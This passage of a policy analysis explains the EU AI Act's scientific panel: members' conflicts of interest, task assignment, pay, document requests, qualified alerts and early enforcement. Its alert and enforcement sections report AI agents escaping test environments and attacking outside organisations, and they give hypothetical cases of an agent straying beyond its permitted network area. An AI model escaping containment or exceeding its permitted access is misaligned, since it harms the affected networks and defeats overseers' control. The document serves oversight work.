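Brundage must declare his years at OpenAI because they fall within the five-year period, but they don't bar him from serving. The rule is weaker on shares. Members must declare them only if they reach €10,000 or 5% of the votes in a single company, so a member could hold €9,000 of shares in each of five AI companies, €45,000 in total, without reporting any of them under that question. A final question covers anything else that could seem to undermine independence, but the answer depends on the applicant's own judgement.

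The AI Office also checks applicants against public information, such as their publications. This should reveal a grant that a candidate forgot to mention, but it won't reveal private consulting work or shares.

The Commission publishes the members' biographies and declarations of interests in a single file and asks search engines not to index the declarations, so readers have to go to the Commission's page to find them. Because the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions on conflicts of interest, an outsider may learn that a member has an interest without learning whether the Commission has restricted that member's work. Publishing the restrictions next to the declarations would solve this.

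### Members whose employers have something at stake

Article 10(2) applies to the expert personally. When an AI company hires an organisation to test a model, the contract is between the company and the organisation, so a literal reading allows the organisation's staff to sit on the panel. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the German members, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Such testing usually requires an agreement with the developer on access and confidentiality, even if the developer doesn't pay for it.

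Read literally, the ban can exclude a professor who advises an AI company for two days a year but allow the director of a small organisation that earns 40% of its income from that company, who has at least as much reason to please it. But if the ban covered every employer's contracts, it would exclude researchers from any university with a corporate grant. The Commission therefore has to consider how much the organisation depends on the company and what the member does in the organisation.

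Adam Gleave's position raises a different problem. He is chief executive of FAR.AI, according to El Cronista's *UN*, and FAR.AI leads the AI Office's CBRN contract. Article 10(2) doesn't cover this, because the Commission isn't the kind of provider the rule applies to. But the panel advises the Office on how to test models, and FAR.AI sells such tests to the Office. Gleave could recommend methods that suit his own organisation, or review its work. The Office can prevent this without removing him by keeping him out of any advice on FAR.AI's results or on the specifications of future tenders.

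Some members have also publicly expressed views on AI risk. In September 2026, after a summer of security breaches that included one by OpenAI's agents, El Cronista reported that Moës and Gleave had attributed the absence of a major AI catastrophe either to chance or to the models' narrow objectives. Weeks later, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. If either man helped draft those questions, OpenAI might accuse him of bias. But a general view about AI risk is different from a verdict on a particular company, and it would be difficult to find an expert on loss of control who had never expressed a view about the risk.

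### Whether conflicts can be managed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, took the strictest view, and did so before the call opened. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission, ICCL argued that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed. It said AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL argued that the Commission and the member states should have no trouble filling the panel with people who have no such ties, because they already fund excellent academics. If they did run short, it suggested, experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

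ICCL also cited *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a March 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice, as a case in which a company had successfully challenged a decision because the experts behind it were not objectively impartial. Objective impartiality includes appearances, so a provider might get a decision annulled without proving that an expert was biased, if the Commission had failed to rule out reasonable doubts about impartiality.

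Zenner was more accepting of industry ties. He wrote that the best people in the field often have research grants, testing contracts or policy work with companies. He considered these ties acceptable if enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group. He particularly wanted independent evaluators with experience finding dangerous capabilities in models.

Zenner's argument works better for a vote of the whole panel than for its everyday tasks, which the Commission can give to a lead member and two contributors. If the lead member has a grant from the company in question, the independence of the 57 uninvolved members is little help. ICCL's solution would avoid this problem, but it would exclude many experienced evaluators and goes further than the Act. Article 68(4), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts,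 so the legislators expected some to arise.

With 60 members to choose from, the Commission can usually find three who have no ties to a given company, but it may struggle in narrow fields. If only four members understood radiological weapons and two of them had ties to the company, the Commission couldn't find three specialists without such ties. It would have to accept a smaller team, restrict what one member does, or look outside the panel.

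### Abate's place on the list

Alessandro Abate, whose appointment as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser became public in August 2026, was still on the published list of panel members on 5 November. The page mentions a panel meeting on 9 October, so it had been updated since his appointment. His name may have been left there by mistake, and the listing doesn't prove he takes part in the panel's work.

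Article 10(2) doesn't prevent him from holding both posts, since it concerns ties to AI providers. Article 68(4) is a bigger obstacle because panel members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" when carrying out their tasks, whereas an adviser inside the Office normally answers to its management.

Under the regulation, if the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether this would affect the member's current panel work and, if so, give that work to someone else. The regulation has no similar rule for members who join the Office's staff. Abate could still step back from panel work, but he would then be holding a seat that someone on the reserve list could use.

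Resignation would be simpler and would not breach the quotas. Italy would still have two members, and even a replacement from outside the EU and EEA would leave exactly 48 members from within them. If Abate has already stepped down, the Commission should correct the list, because the regulation requires it to publish the names of the appointed experts without undue delay.

### Reactions to the membership

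Most of the public praise has come from institutions with people on the panel. ELLIS presented its ten places as proof of its researchers' quality, and the rector in Ostrava called the appointments a major success for his university and for Czech science. Quattrociocchi told Key4biz that the panel would put Europe's scientific capacity to use, and that its aim was not to set regulation against innovation. They could all be expected to welcome the appointments, so their comments are weak evidence of whether the Commission chose well.

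Zenner's and ICCL's articles are more useful as standards for judging the selection, although both appeared before the appointments. Zenner asked for independent evaluators and specialists in advanced AI, and several were appointed, including Hobbhahn, Gleave and Bengio. ICCL would probably object to at least Hobbhahn and Gleave because of their organisations' work.

AI companies and their trade associations don't appear to have publicly criticised any of the members. They have little to gain from doing so now, because a company that spots a conflict of interest can raise it later in court.

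## Assigning work to panel members and giving them information

For most tasks, the Commission can appoint a team of three from the scientific panel's 60 members to advise the AI Office or a national authority. A team can also ask for a company's internal documents if 20 panel members support the request and the Office and the Commission approve it.

### What the panel can work on

Article 68(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in *Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, lists the panel's tasks. The examples in the table are invented.

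| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Alerting the Office to systemic risks | Warning that a new model can plan cyberattacks on power grids |
| Developing tools and methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks | Checking whether a contractor's test still separates strong models from weak ones |
| Advising on which models pose systemic risk | Assessing a provider's claim that its model is harmless despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP |
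| Advising on the classification of other models and systems | Judging whether a video generator counts as general-purpose |
| Contributing to tools and templates | Drafting a standard form for test results |
| Supporting market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the rules on AI systems | Finding out why a recruitment tool ranks women lower |
| Supporting cross-border investigations | Testing the same chatbot in four languages |
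| Supporting the Union safeguard procedure | Advising on whether one country was right to restrict an AI system after another objected |

The Office doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, but ignoring it could cause problems. The Commission normally has to publish the panel's opinions, and a provider could quote a favourable one in court.

### How a task gets its team

The European Commission's implementing regulation allows the Commission to appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. The Commission must consult the panel's chair and the members it is considering, and members can put themselves forward. It chooses appointees for their expertise and availability, and takes into account conflicts of interest and security concerns.

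If the Office doubted a provider's figure for training compute, it might appoint a specialist in compute measurement as rapporteur, with an engineer who has trained large models and a statistician as contributors. Members may not delegate their responsibilities, so a professor couldn't pass the task to a doctoral student. If one of the three had to drop out, the Commission would appoint a replacement.

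The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre jointly provide the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest, checks that members carry out their tasks, and processes requests from national authorities. The panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, but the secretariat must propose them and agree to them.

The regulation is inconsistent about who makes the appointments. Article 7 assigns the task to the Commission, Articles 15 and 19 refer to rapporteurs appointed by the secretariat, and recital 6 mentions the chair and the secretariat together. The European Commission's 2025 call for experts also named the secretariat, and allowed "one or more contributors" instead of two. Most of this matters little in practice, because the secretariat consists of Commission departments. Recital 6 is the exception because it would have the chair decide jointly with the secretariat,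 but it isn't binding, and Article 7 gives him only a right to be consulted.

### Who gets paid

Members are paid only for work as a rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. The regulation allows them to start other work at any time, including a qualified alert, but they are not paid for it. They receive no fee for attending meetings or commenting on colleagues' drafts, although under the call they are expected to do both. The Commission reimburses travel and, where the secretariat considers it appropriate, subsistence, within its budget.

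The call gives no daily rate and no cap on days or total pay. It refers only to "the provisions in force at the Commission". The EU's financial rules on paid outside experts require the fee to be fixed and announced in advance, so members should know it before they accept a task. The Commission has paid members of other scientific committees €385 for each day of a meeting, with a rapporteur's fee that depended on the workload. At €385 a day, a task that took three people 15 days each would cost €17,325, compared with €40,500 at the €900 a day assumed earlier for contractors.

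*The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, a forum post advertising the call, said that membership "helps fund your own work" and was not a full-time commitment. The claim about funding is true only for members whom the Commission picks for tasks.

The pay rule also affects which risks the panel examines. A member with 15 free days can earn a fee by reviewing a benchmark for the Office, or spend those days unpaid on a model that the Office hasn't asked about. A tenured professor may find it easier to afford the second option than someone at a small non-profit. The Commission has a reasonable argument for the rule, because it couldn't control the cost if it paid for any work that members chose to start. It could still set aside a small annual budget, say 100 days, for work that the members choose together. A cheaper solution is for the Office to formally request work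 that members suggest, so that they are paid for it. According to the European Commission, the Office invited members in November 2026 to propose topics.

### Getting documents from a company

The panel cannot demand anything from a provider, but it can ask the Commission to send a request for information under Article 91 and then ask to see the reply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists this among the panel's main powers, but the Office or the Commission can stop the process at several points.

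| Step | Who acts | Can the Office or the Commission stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a rapporteur for the task | Commission | Yes, by appointing nobody |
| 2. Authorise the request | At least one third of members | No |
| 3. Submit the request with reasons | Rapporteur | No, but the Office can ask for more information, which delays the two-week deadline |
| 4. Test whether the request is necessary and proportionate | AI Office | Yes, but the Office must give reasons |
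| 5. Prepare a decision | AI Office | Yes, because the Office "may" prepare one but doesn't have to |
| 6. Send the request to the provider | Commission | Yes, because the decision is the Commission's |
| 7. Explain how the team will protect the information | Rapporteur | Yes, if the Office foresees a risk to security or confidentiality |
| 8. Read the documents for a limited time | Rapporteur and contributors | The Office can refuse to extend the time |

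One third means 20 members when all 60 seats are filled, and 19 if three are empty. The request must name the rapporteur and contributors and state its purpose. It must also show that the rapporteur can't complete the task without the information, and that the amount and detail requested are no more than the task needs. A request for all safety tests of the model would probably not meet these conditions, but one for the logs of the three cyber tests behind the provider's claim of low risk is much more likely to.

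The Office has two weeks to process a complete request. That deadline doesn't cover the Commission's formal decision or the provider's time to respond. If members take two weeks to authorise the request, the Office uses its full two weeks, and the provider gets four weeks to respond, the team will wait at least eight weeks. A rapporteur should therefore draft the request for documents at the start of a task.

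Before receiving the documents, the rapporteur must promise to use them only for the stated purpose and must describe how the team will keep them safe. Article 17 requires this only of the rapporteur, but under recital 12 the contributors should do the same. The Office would be wise to ask the contributors too, since a leak by one of them would do as much damage.

The other 57 members never see the documents, including those who authorised the request. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for the panel to act on what the team finds. If the documents suggested that a qualified alert was needed, approving it would take 31 votes, at least 28 of them from members who hadn't read the documents. The team could describe its findings in general terms, but the regulation doesn't specify how much it may reveal to colleagues. The rules of procedure should specify this before the first case.

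Members can also contribute to a request that the Office sends on its own initiative, as they did in autumn 2026 with the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is faster because it needs no vote. However, Article 17 gives access only to information that the Commission requested because the panel asked it to, so members who suggest questions to the Office are not guaranteed to see the answers.

### When the Commission appoints no rapporteur

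The biggest weakness is in the first step, because only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can ask for documents. Members can start work on their own initiative, but the Commission does not have to appoint a rapporteur for them. Without one, they could not request a provider's test logs even if all 60 members agreed they needed them. The Commission would not have to give reasons for appointing nobody, whereas the Office must give reasons when it rejects a request at step 4.

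This would matter most when the panel disagrees with the Office. If the Office had accepted a provider's safety report but several members thought the tests were too weak, the Office would be deciding whether to help them check its own judgement.

The Commission has good reasons to want some control, but the one-third vote and the test of necessity already deal with its concerns. Documents about dangerous capabilities shouldn't circulate because one member is curious, and a provider will be more open with a regulator that shares the provider's secrets sparingly. Members without a rapporteur can still base an alert on public evidence or their own tests, but they would struggle to support a warning this way about a model that a company uses only internally.

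The panel's rules of procedure could solve much of the problem, because they must cover how the panel carries out its tasks. The regulation gives others the power to appoint a rapporteur, so the rules can't give it to the panel. But the secretariat has to agree to the rules, so it could use them to commit that if, for example, ten members support a task, it will appoint a rapporteur within two weeks or explain in writing why not.

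Whether the rules do this is not yet public. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists no rules of procedure, although the regulation requires the secretariat to publish them without undue delay. The panel may not have adopted any by then. The Advisory Forum, a separate body of stakeholders, adopted its own rules on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

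The regulation lets the panel vote by silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. This could cause trouble for requests for company documents, because the regulation requires a third of the members to have authorised such a request, and a provider could argue that members who didn't reply to an email haven't authorised anything. When the rules appear, it will also be worth checking whether they address this.

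### Evaluating a model for the Commission

The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation under Article 92(2). In that role, a member can work with the model itself and doesn't need the support of 20 colleagues.

If appointing a panel member to test a model could compromise the member's panel work, the Commission must reassign that work, but this duty covers only current tasks. A member who has finished writing an alert about a model could therefore be appointed to test the same model. That member would know what to look for, but would also have a reason to prove the alert right. The Commission could have the member help design the test and have others run it and grade the results.

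Panel members are better suited to designing and reviewing evaluations than to running them alone. The earlier workload estimate assumed 40 person-weeks for each evaluation, which would take one person with another job most of a year. The panel's pay rule applies only to rapporteurs and contributors, so it doesn't cover this work, and the Commission would need a separate agreement with each evaluator.

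### Helping national authorities

Article 69 of the AI Act allows member states to call on the panel's experts. An authority sends its request through the AI Office, explaining what it needs and why the help is necessary and proportionate. The request must concern the authority's supervision of AI systems under the Act. The Office must decide within two weeks of receiving the full request and give reasons if it refuses. If the Office accepts, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, which is optional for other tasks.

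The Office also has to consider how busy the panel is and whether every member state has fair access to it. If each panel member took one task, the panel could form 20 teams, too few for all 27 EU countries to have one at once. In practice, fewer would be available because the Office needs teams for its own tasks and some panel members will be unavailable. A large authority that sends five requests at once could leave few teams for countries with fewer specialists, which probably need the panel more.

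The two-week deadline applies to the decision on the request. The regulation sets no deadline for the advice itself, so an authority should plan for more than two weeks.

Article 69 allows the EU to charge member states for the experts' help, but the implementing regulation sets no fee. It is also uncertain whether the experts will be paid, because the pay rule covers tasks requested by the AI Office, and here the Office only approves someone else's request. The simplest reading is that an approved request counts as the Office's own. The Commission should confirm this before it asks an expert to spend three weeks on a case in another country.

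A team working for a national authority can also ask a model's provider for documents, since this work is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3). The team would need the same 20 authorisations. Only the team could read the documents, so the authority would receive advice based on evidence it hadn't seen, which may be difficult to defend if the provider appeals.

### Hearings and publication

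The panel can hold thematic hearings to gather evidence from companies, researchers and others. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it, and the secretariat must agree. Requests for documents need 20 members, so a hearing is easier to request, but the panel can't force anyone to attend or answer.

The secretariat must publish each hearing's participants and conclusions, so a company is unlikely to discuss trade secrets there. Hearings are more useful for general questions on which several companies and outside researchers could give competing answers, such as how developers detect a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

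The table compares the publication duties in the regulation with the Commission's page as it stood on 5 November 2026.

| What the secretariat must publish | On the page |
|---|---|
| Members' names | Yes |
| CVs and declarations of interests | Yes, with biographies in place of full CVs |
| Declarations of confidentiality and commitment | Yes |
| Rules of procedure | No |
| Opinions and recommendations | None listed |
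| Participants in hearings and conclusions | None listed |

The last two rows are not yet a concern because the panel was still scoping its first projects in late November. The secretariat may withhold opinions that would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. The call also includes the exceptions in the EU's law on access to documents. These protect investigations, so opinions on open cases may stay secret for some time.

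The regulation doesn't require the secretariat to publish the names of rapporteurs, the panel's requests for company information or the reasons for refusing them. The Office must regularly report the requests and its decisions on them to the AI Board, but not to the public. The European Commission's account of the Board's meeting on 18 November mentions a presentation by the panel's chair but no such report, possibly because there had been no requests. A yearly count of requests, approvals and refusals wouldn't reveal trade secrets, and it would show whether the panel can get the information it needs even when the Office doesn't want it to ask.

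## Issuing and handling a qualified alert

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the scientific panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. The panel can send one without anyone's permission. Once 31 of the panel's 60 members have voted for an alert, the Office has two weeks to act on it or close it. By 25 November 2026, the Commission had not announced any alerts.

### Grounds and contents

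The text of the law is in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The panel may send an alert if it "has reason to suspect" either of two things:

- (a) a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level
- (b) a general-purpose model meets the conditions in Article 51, which determine whether a model counts as posing systemic risk

Suspicion is enough because the Office, unlike the panel, has the power to find out more. But under ground (a) the panel must identify a particular danger. A finding that a named model can break into company networks without help would probably qualify, but a general worry that models are becoming harder to control wouldn't. The Act doesn't define "at Union level". A danger to people or markets in several member states should meet that test, but a fault that affects one company's customers in one country probably wouldn't.

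Ground (b) is mainly useful in two cases. A provider may have trained a model above the compute threshold without telling the Commission, although Article 52 requires it to do so within two weeks. Or a model may fall below the threshold but match the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The choice of ground matters because Article 52(4), on designating models, and Article 92(1)(b), on evaluating them, refer to alerts under ground (a) but not ground (b). The Commission can use both powers without any alert, so it could still act if the panel cited only ground (b). But if the evidence supports both grounds, the panel should cite both.

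The alert must give reasons and include at least:

- a point of contact at the provider
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative

For a provider outside the EU, the authorised representative is the obvious contact. The first item refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", even though an alert under ground (b) may be the first suggestion that the model belongs in that category. Members should still supply the contact so that the Office has no reason to call the alert incomplete.

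### From draft to decision

The European Commission's implementing regulation on the panel sets out the procedure in Articles 7, 18 and 19:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they may do at any time. They don't need a rapporteur or a minimum number of supporters.
2. They gather evidence and write the draft.
3. The panel votes. The alert needs a simple majority of all members, not just of those who vote.
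4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the Office must provide. The same interface must allow the panel to correct, modify or withdraw an alert.
5. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
6. Before it uses any of these powers, the Office informs the AI Board.
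7. The secretariat consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures.

The Board expected its next meeting after the one on 18 November 2026 to be in early March 2027, so the Office will usually have to inform it in writing. Informing the Board is enough for a request for information, but an evaluation requires consulting it.

The appointments in step 7 are compulsory, whereas for most panel tasks the Commission can choose not to appoint anyone. The regulation doesn't say whether members who wrote the alert may be appointed. They would know the evidence best, but a provider could accuse them of defending their own conclusion. One of the three appointees could be a member who wrote the alert, and the other two could be members who didn't.

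The two-week deadline covers only the first decision. An Article 91 letter asking the provider for documents counts as a measure, so the Office can meet the deadline by sending one. The investigation that follows has no deadline.

### Evidence members can gather without the provider

Members can test many models themselves and use what others have published.

| Source | What it can show | Main limitation |
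|---|---|---|
| The provider's published safety reports | Test results, and sometimes the model's size and training data | The provider chooses what to include |
| The model's public API | What users can make the model do | The provider's filters hide some capabilities |
| Downloadable model weights | What the model can do after someone removes its refusals | Few of the most capable models are available this way |
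| Independent evaluators | Results from tests with deeper access | Confidentiality agreements may cover the details |
| Victims of an incident and their security firms | What an AI agent did on their network | They may not know which model it used |
| Published user numbers | How widely companies and individuals use the model | The figures often come from the provider |

Incident databases are useful for finding such reports, but members should check the originals. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), summarises a warning by Henna Virkkunen and other EU officials that some models had already escaped. The monitor classed it as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm. Weeks earlier, The Next Web had reported that an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face,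 a platform where developers share AI models. A search limited to actual incidents could miss the entry.

Testing through an API can also become expensive. If members try 200 tasks ten times each, using 100,000 tokens per attempt at €10 per million, the bill is €2,000. Long agent tasks using two million tokens per attempt would raise it to €40,000. The rules on members' expenses don't mention computing, so members or their employers may have to pay, which would favour members at well-funded laboratories.

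Members may also have information that they can't use in an alert. A researcher whose organisation tested a model under a confidentiality agreement can't include the results unless the agreement allows it. Documents that the Commission obtained for a panel task are similarly restricted, because the rapporteur has promised to use them only for the stated purpose. A rapporteur who thinks that a review might lead to an alert should therefore say so in the original request.

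Employees of AI companies are another possible source. The Commission has introduced a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel may never see the submissions the Office receives through these tools, because the rules on alerts don't entitle members to read them. When it closes an alert, the Office may therefore know more than the panel.

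### How an alert can lead to designation

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk under Article 52, though the Commission can also do so on its own initiative. Designation brings the extra duties in Article 55 and ends the open-source exemption.

The Commission has to judge the model against the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

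- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end users

Members can often supply evidence on benchmarks and may be able to estimate compute, but user numbers usually have to come from the provider. The Act doesn't specify how many of these criteria a model must meet or how much weight each carries, so reach could matter a great deal for a mediocre model with a huge number of users and hardly at all for one that can design a pathogen.

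Article 19 of the implementing regulation requires the Office to close an alert unless it takes a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. Designation falls under Article 52, so, read literally, the rule would require an Office that wanted only to designate the model to close the alert first. In practice, the Office can keep the alert open by sending the provider a request for information, which also collects the facts it needs for designation.

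Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, giving new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

### Worked case: a dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model on Monday 11 January 2027. Its technical report lists 70 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens. By the six-operations rule of thumb, training took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 41% below the threshold, so the company hasn't notified the Commission.

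A panel member who studies cyber offence downloads the model's weights, trains it to stop refusing requests and tests it on 40 simulated break-ins. It completes 18, compared with three for a typical model of the same size and 20 for a model already on the Commission's systemic-risk list.

With only 40 tasks, the new model's true success rate could be from about 31% to 60% (a 95% confidence interval), compared with 3% to 20% for the typical model. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The test is too small to show that the new model is as capable as the listed one, but it gives the panel reason to suspect it.

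| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 January | Three members decide to prepare an alert on both grounds |
| 1 February | They send colleagues a draft with the test results |
| 12 February | The vote closes with 34 in favour, 9 against and 17 not voting, so the alert passes |
| 15 February | The panel sends the alert, and the Office has until 1 March |
| 22 February | The Office asks for the full test logs, so the alert is no longer complete |
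| 26 February | The members send the logs, and the Office has until 12 March |
| 10 March | The Office informs the AI Board |
| 12 March | The Office decides to request information from the provider |
| 16 April | The provider replies |
| 1 July | The Commission designates the model |

The Office makes its first decision 60 days after the model's release. The panel takes 35 of those days and the Office takes 25. Designation takes another 111 days, and the law sets no time limit for this step.

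The nine opponents might reasonably argue that success on a simulated network doesn't prove a risk to the EU. The drafters could answer by giving evidence that the simulation resembles networks common in Europe, or by repeating the test on different software.

In this example, the Office can download the model and repeat the test without asking the provider. If the model were available only through an API, the member might see just six successes because of the provider's filters. The Office's legal position would also be weaker, because Article 92(1)(b) allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks of models "with systemic risk", and this model isn't yet in that category. Article 90 is broader and lets the Commission use any of its powers over model providers to assess an alert. The Office could rely on that wording, but it would be safer to request documents first and evaluate the model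 if they proved insufficient.

After designation, the provider of an open model would have to assess the risks and protect the versions it still controls, but it couldn't recall copies people have already downloaded. The months between release and designation therefore matter more for an open model than for one that the provider can update.

### Worked case: an incident with a listed model

Suppose that on Tuesday 1 June 2027 a Portuguese electricity distributor discloses that an AI agent has entered its network. Another company was using the agent to test its own defences, and the agent continued into the distributor's systems. The underlying model is already on the Commission's list, so only ground (a) is useful.

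The provider has to report serious incidents to the Office, so the Office may already know about this one. The panel would add little by describing the same events again, but it could establish whether the incident was a one-off.

The distributor gives two members its network logs. They reproduce the situation in a simulated network, using the ordinary API, and the agent leaves its permitted area in seven of 50 attempts. This result makes it harder for the provider to blame a single customer's mistake.

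The members start their draft on 3 June, and the vote closes on 11 June. Five members don't take part because their employers work with the provider. Their absence doesn't lower the requirement, so the alert needs 31 votes from the other 55. It gets 33, with nine against and 13 not voting. If three of the supporters hadn't voted, the alert would have failed with 30 votes for and nine against.

The panel sends the alert on Monday 14 June, which gives the Office until 28 June. The Office informs the Board on 21 June and asks the provider for its logs on 25 June. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur who specialises in agents, along with a cybersecurity expert and one of the two members who ran the simulation.

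They could advise the Office to evaluate the model itself, which it must do before the Commission can request mitigation. They could also help decide which version to test and how many attempts to make. If the provider has released a fix by then, the Office should test both versions, since the old one may still be running in customers' products.

The case would be harder if the agent had escaped from the provider's own laboratory while running on an unreleased model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The provider could argue that an unreleased research model falls outside the Act's definition, so the panel had no power to send an alert about it. The panel could best respond with evidence that a released model behaves the same way, and could then send an alert about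 that model instead.

### Getting to 31 votes

Because the rule counts all members, not voting has the same effect as voting against. The next table assumes that all 60 seats are filled.

| Members who vote | Share of them who must be in favour |
|---|---|
| 60 | 52% |
| 50 | 62% |
| 40 | 78% |
| 35 | 89% |
| 31 | 100% |

Panel members have other jobs, and the best test results may be in a field that few of them know. A lawyer or a virologist may hesitate to vote on a cyber test after reading ten pages about it. Abstaining makes the alert less likely to pass, even though it feels cautious. To reduce this problem, two members outside the drafting group could review the evidence and write a page about it for the others. The panel could also set a short voting period, such as five working days, with reminders from the chair.

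A vacancy makes a majority slightly easier to reach. With 57 members, the panel would need 29 votes. A member who has a conflict of interest but keeps the seat makes a majority harder to reach.

The panel could try to save time with a silence procedure, which treats members who do not object as agreeing. But an alert requires a majority decision and, as with requests for company documents, unanswered emails may not count as votes, so recorded votes are safer.

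### Delaying or closing an alert

The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete, and a new two-week period starts once the information arrives. The regulation sets no limit on how often the Office can do this. If the Office asked three times, each time on the last day of the period, and got each answer within a week, its decision could come as late as 77 days after the panel first sent the alert.

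That is the worst case, and a good alert will often need clarification. In the first worked case, the Office would have been careless to act without seeing the logs. But its questions could come faster than unpaid members can answer them. The panel can guard against this by attaching the logs, the exact model version, the instructions given to the model and the failed attempts from the start. It should also name someone to answer questions, because under Article 19 they go to "the requesting member" even though the alert comes from the whole panel.

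It is also unclear whether a change to an alert needs another vote. If every correction required 31 votes, a single question from the Office could delay the alert by weeks. The panel's rules of procedure could let the drafters answer questions and correct errors themselves, and require a new vote only if the conclusion changes.

The regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons or tell the Board when it closes an alert, so closing one is easier than refusing the panel's request for company documents. This is the most serious weakness in the procedure, because an alert matters most when the panel and the Office disagree. After spending weeks gathering evidence and securing a majority, the panel might never learn whether the Office thought the test was flawed, considered the risk too small or lacked the staff to investigate.

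The panel has no right of appeal either, though it can send a new alert with better evidence. Its chair, who briefed the Board about the panel in November 2026, could raise a closed alert with the Board as long as he respected confidentiality. It would be better for the Office to briefly explain every closure in writing. The Commission could introduce this without changing the regulation.

Drafting an alert is unpaid, but if the Office acts on it, the three people who advise on the measures will probably receive a fee, because they are then working for the Office. This creates a small but undesirable incentive, since members with limited time might prefer subjects on which they expect the Office to agree with them.

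### What the panel and the companies gain

Any panel member can already email the Office about a worrying model. A qualified alert takes longer, but it produces a dated document that gives reasons and has majority support. If the model later caused serious harm, Parliament or a court could ask what the Office had known and when. Officials who expect that question have a reason to read the alert carefully, even if the law lets them close it without responding.

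The deadline is also shorter than the four months the Office has to answer a national authority that reports a suspected infringement. Even the worst case above, 77 days with three rounds of questions, would be shorter than that.

The Office notifies the Board only if it plans to act. When it does, member states hear about the investigation before it begins and can contribute what their own authorities know. In the Portuguese case, other governments could check whether the same agent had reached their electricity companies.

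The majority rule also protects providers. The regulation's recitals justify it by the consequences an alert can have for a company, which may face document requests, an evaluation and damage to its reputation. Suppose each of the 60 members independently tested the same harmless model with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. On average, three would get a false alarm, and the chance that at least one did would be about 95%. If a single member could send an alert, the Office would spend much of its time on false alarms. A vote lets colleagues ask how many other tests came out negative.

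A provider has no right to comment before the panel votes. The drafters could still show it their main result and give it a few days to point out errors, as security researchers often do before they publish a flaw. They should skip this step if the provider might use the advance notice to hide evidence, or if the danger is too urgent to wait.

On balance, the majority requirement is worth keeping, since a panel that can't persuade 31 of its members would struggle to persuade a court. The Office's right to close an alert without giving reasons is much harder to defend. Writing an explanation would take the Office perhaps an afternoon, and the panel would learn what evidence to bring next time.

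### Why there has been no public alert

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025, a year before it could enforce the rules on models. It saw this as a way to encourage companies to sign the voluntary code of practice. However, the panel needed to issue the alerts didn't exist until 1 June 2026.

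Its legal basis was also incomplete. Article 90 applied only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The articles on designation took effect a year earlier, so in the interim the Commission could have designated a model after a warning, but it couldn't have forced the provider to hand over documents.

The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It then had little reason to send an alert about the summer's most prominent incidents, because an alert would have given the Office a deadline to start work it was already doing. By 31 July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their models' attacks on outside organisations, as The Financial Express reported, so the Office already knew what had happened.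 In the autumn, panel members helped the Office write questions to both companies.

The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November describes those questions and the early planning of other work, but does not mention an alert. The Commission's summary of the Board meeting five days earlier and Uuk's newsletter of 24 November do not mention one either.

The panel probably hasn't sent an alert, since the Commission has been willing to publicise the panel's smaller contributions. A confidential alert is still possible, because the secretariat's duty to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations has exceptions, and the regulation doesn't say whether an alert counts as either.

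## The first enforcement cases, August to November 2026

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent two rounds of formal questions to model providers. It sent the first to companies across the industry in August. In November it questioned only OpenAI and Anthropic, about tests in which their models had escaped control. By the end of November, the Commission had not announced a model evaluation, a formal proceeding against a provider or a fine.

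| Date in 2026 | Step | Who is known to have done the work |
|---|---|---|
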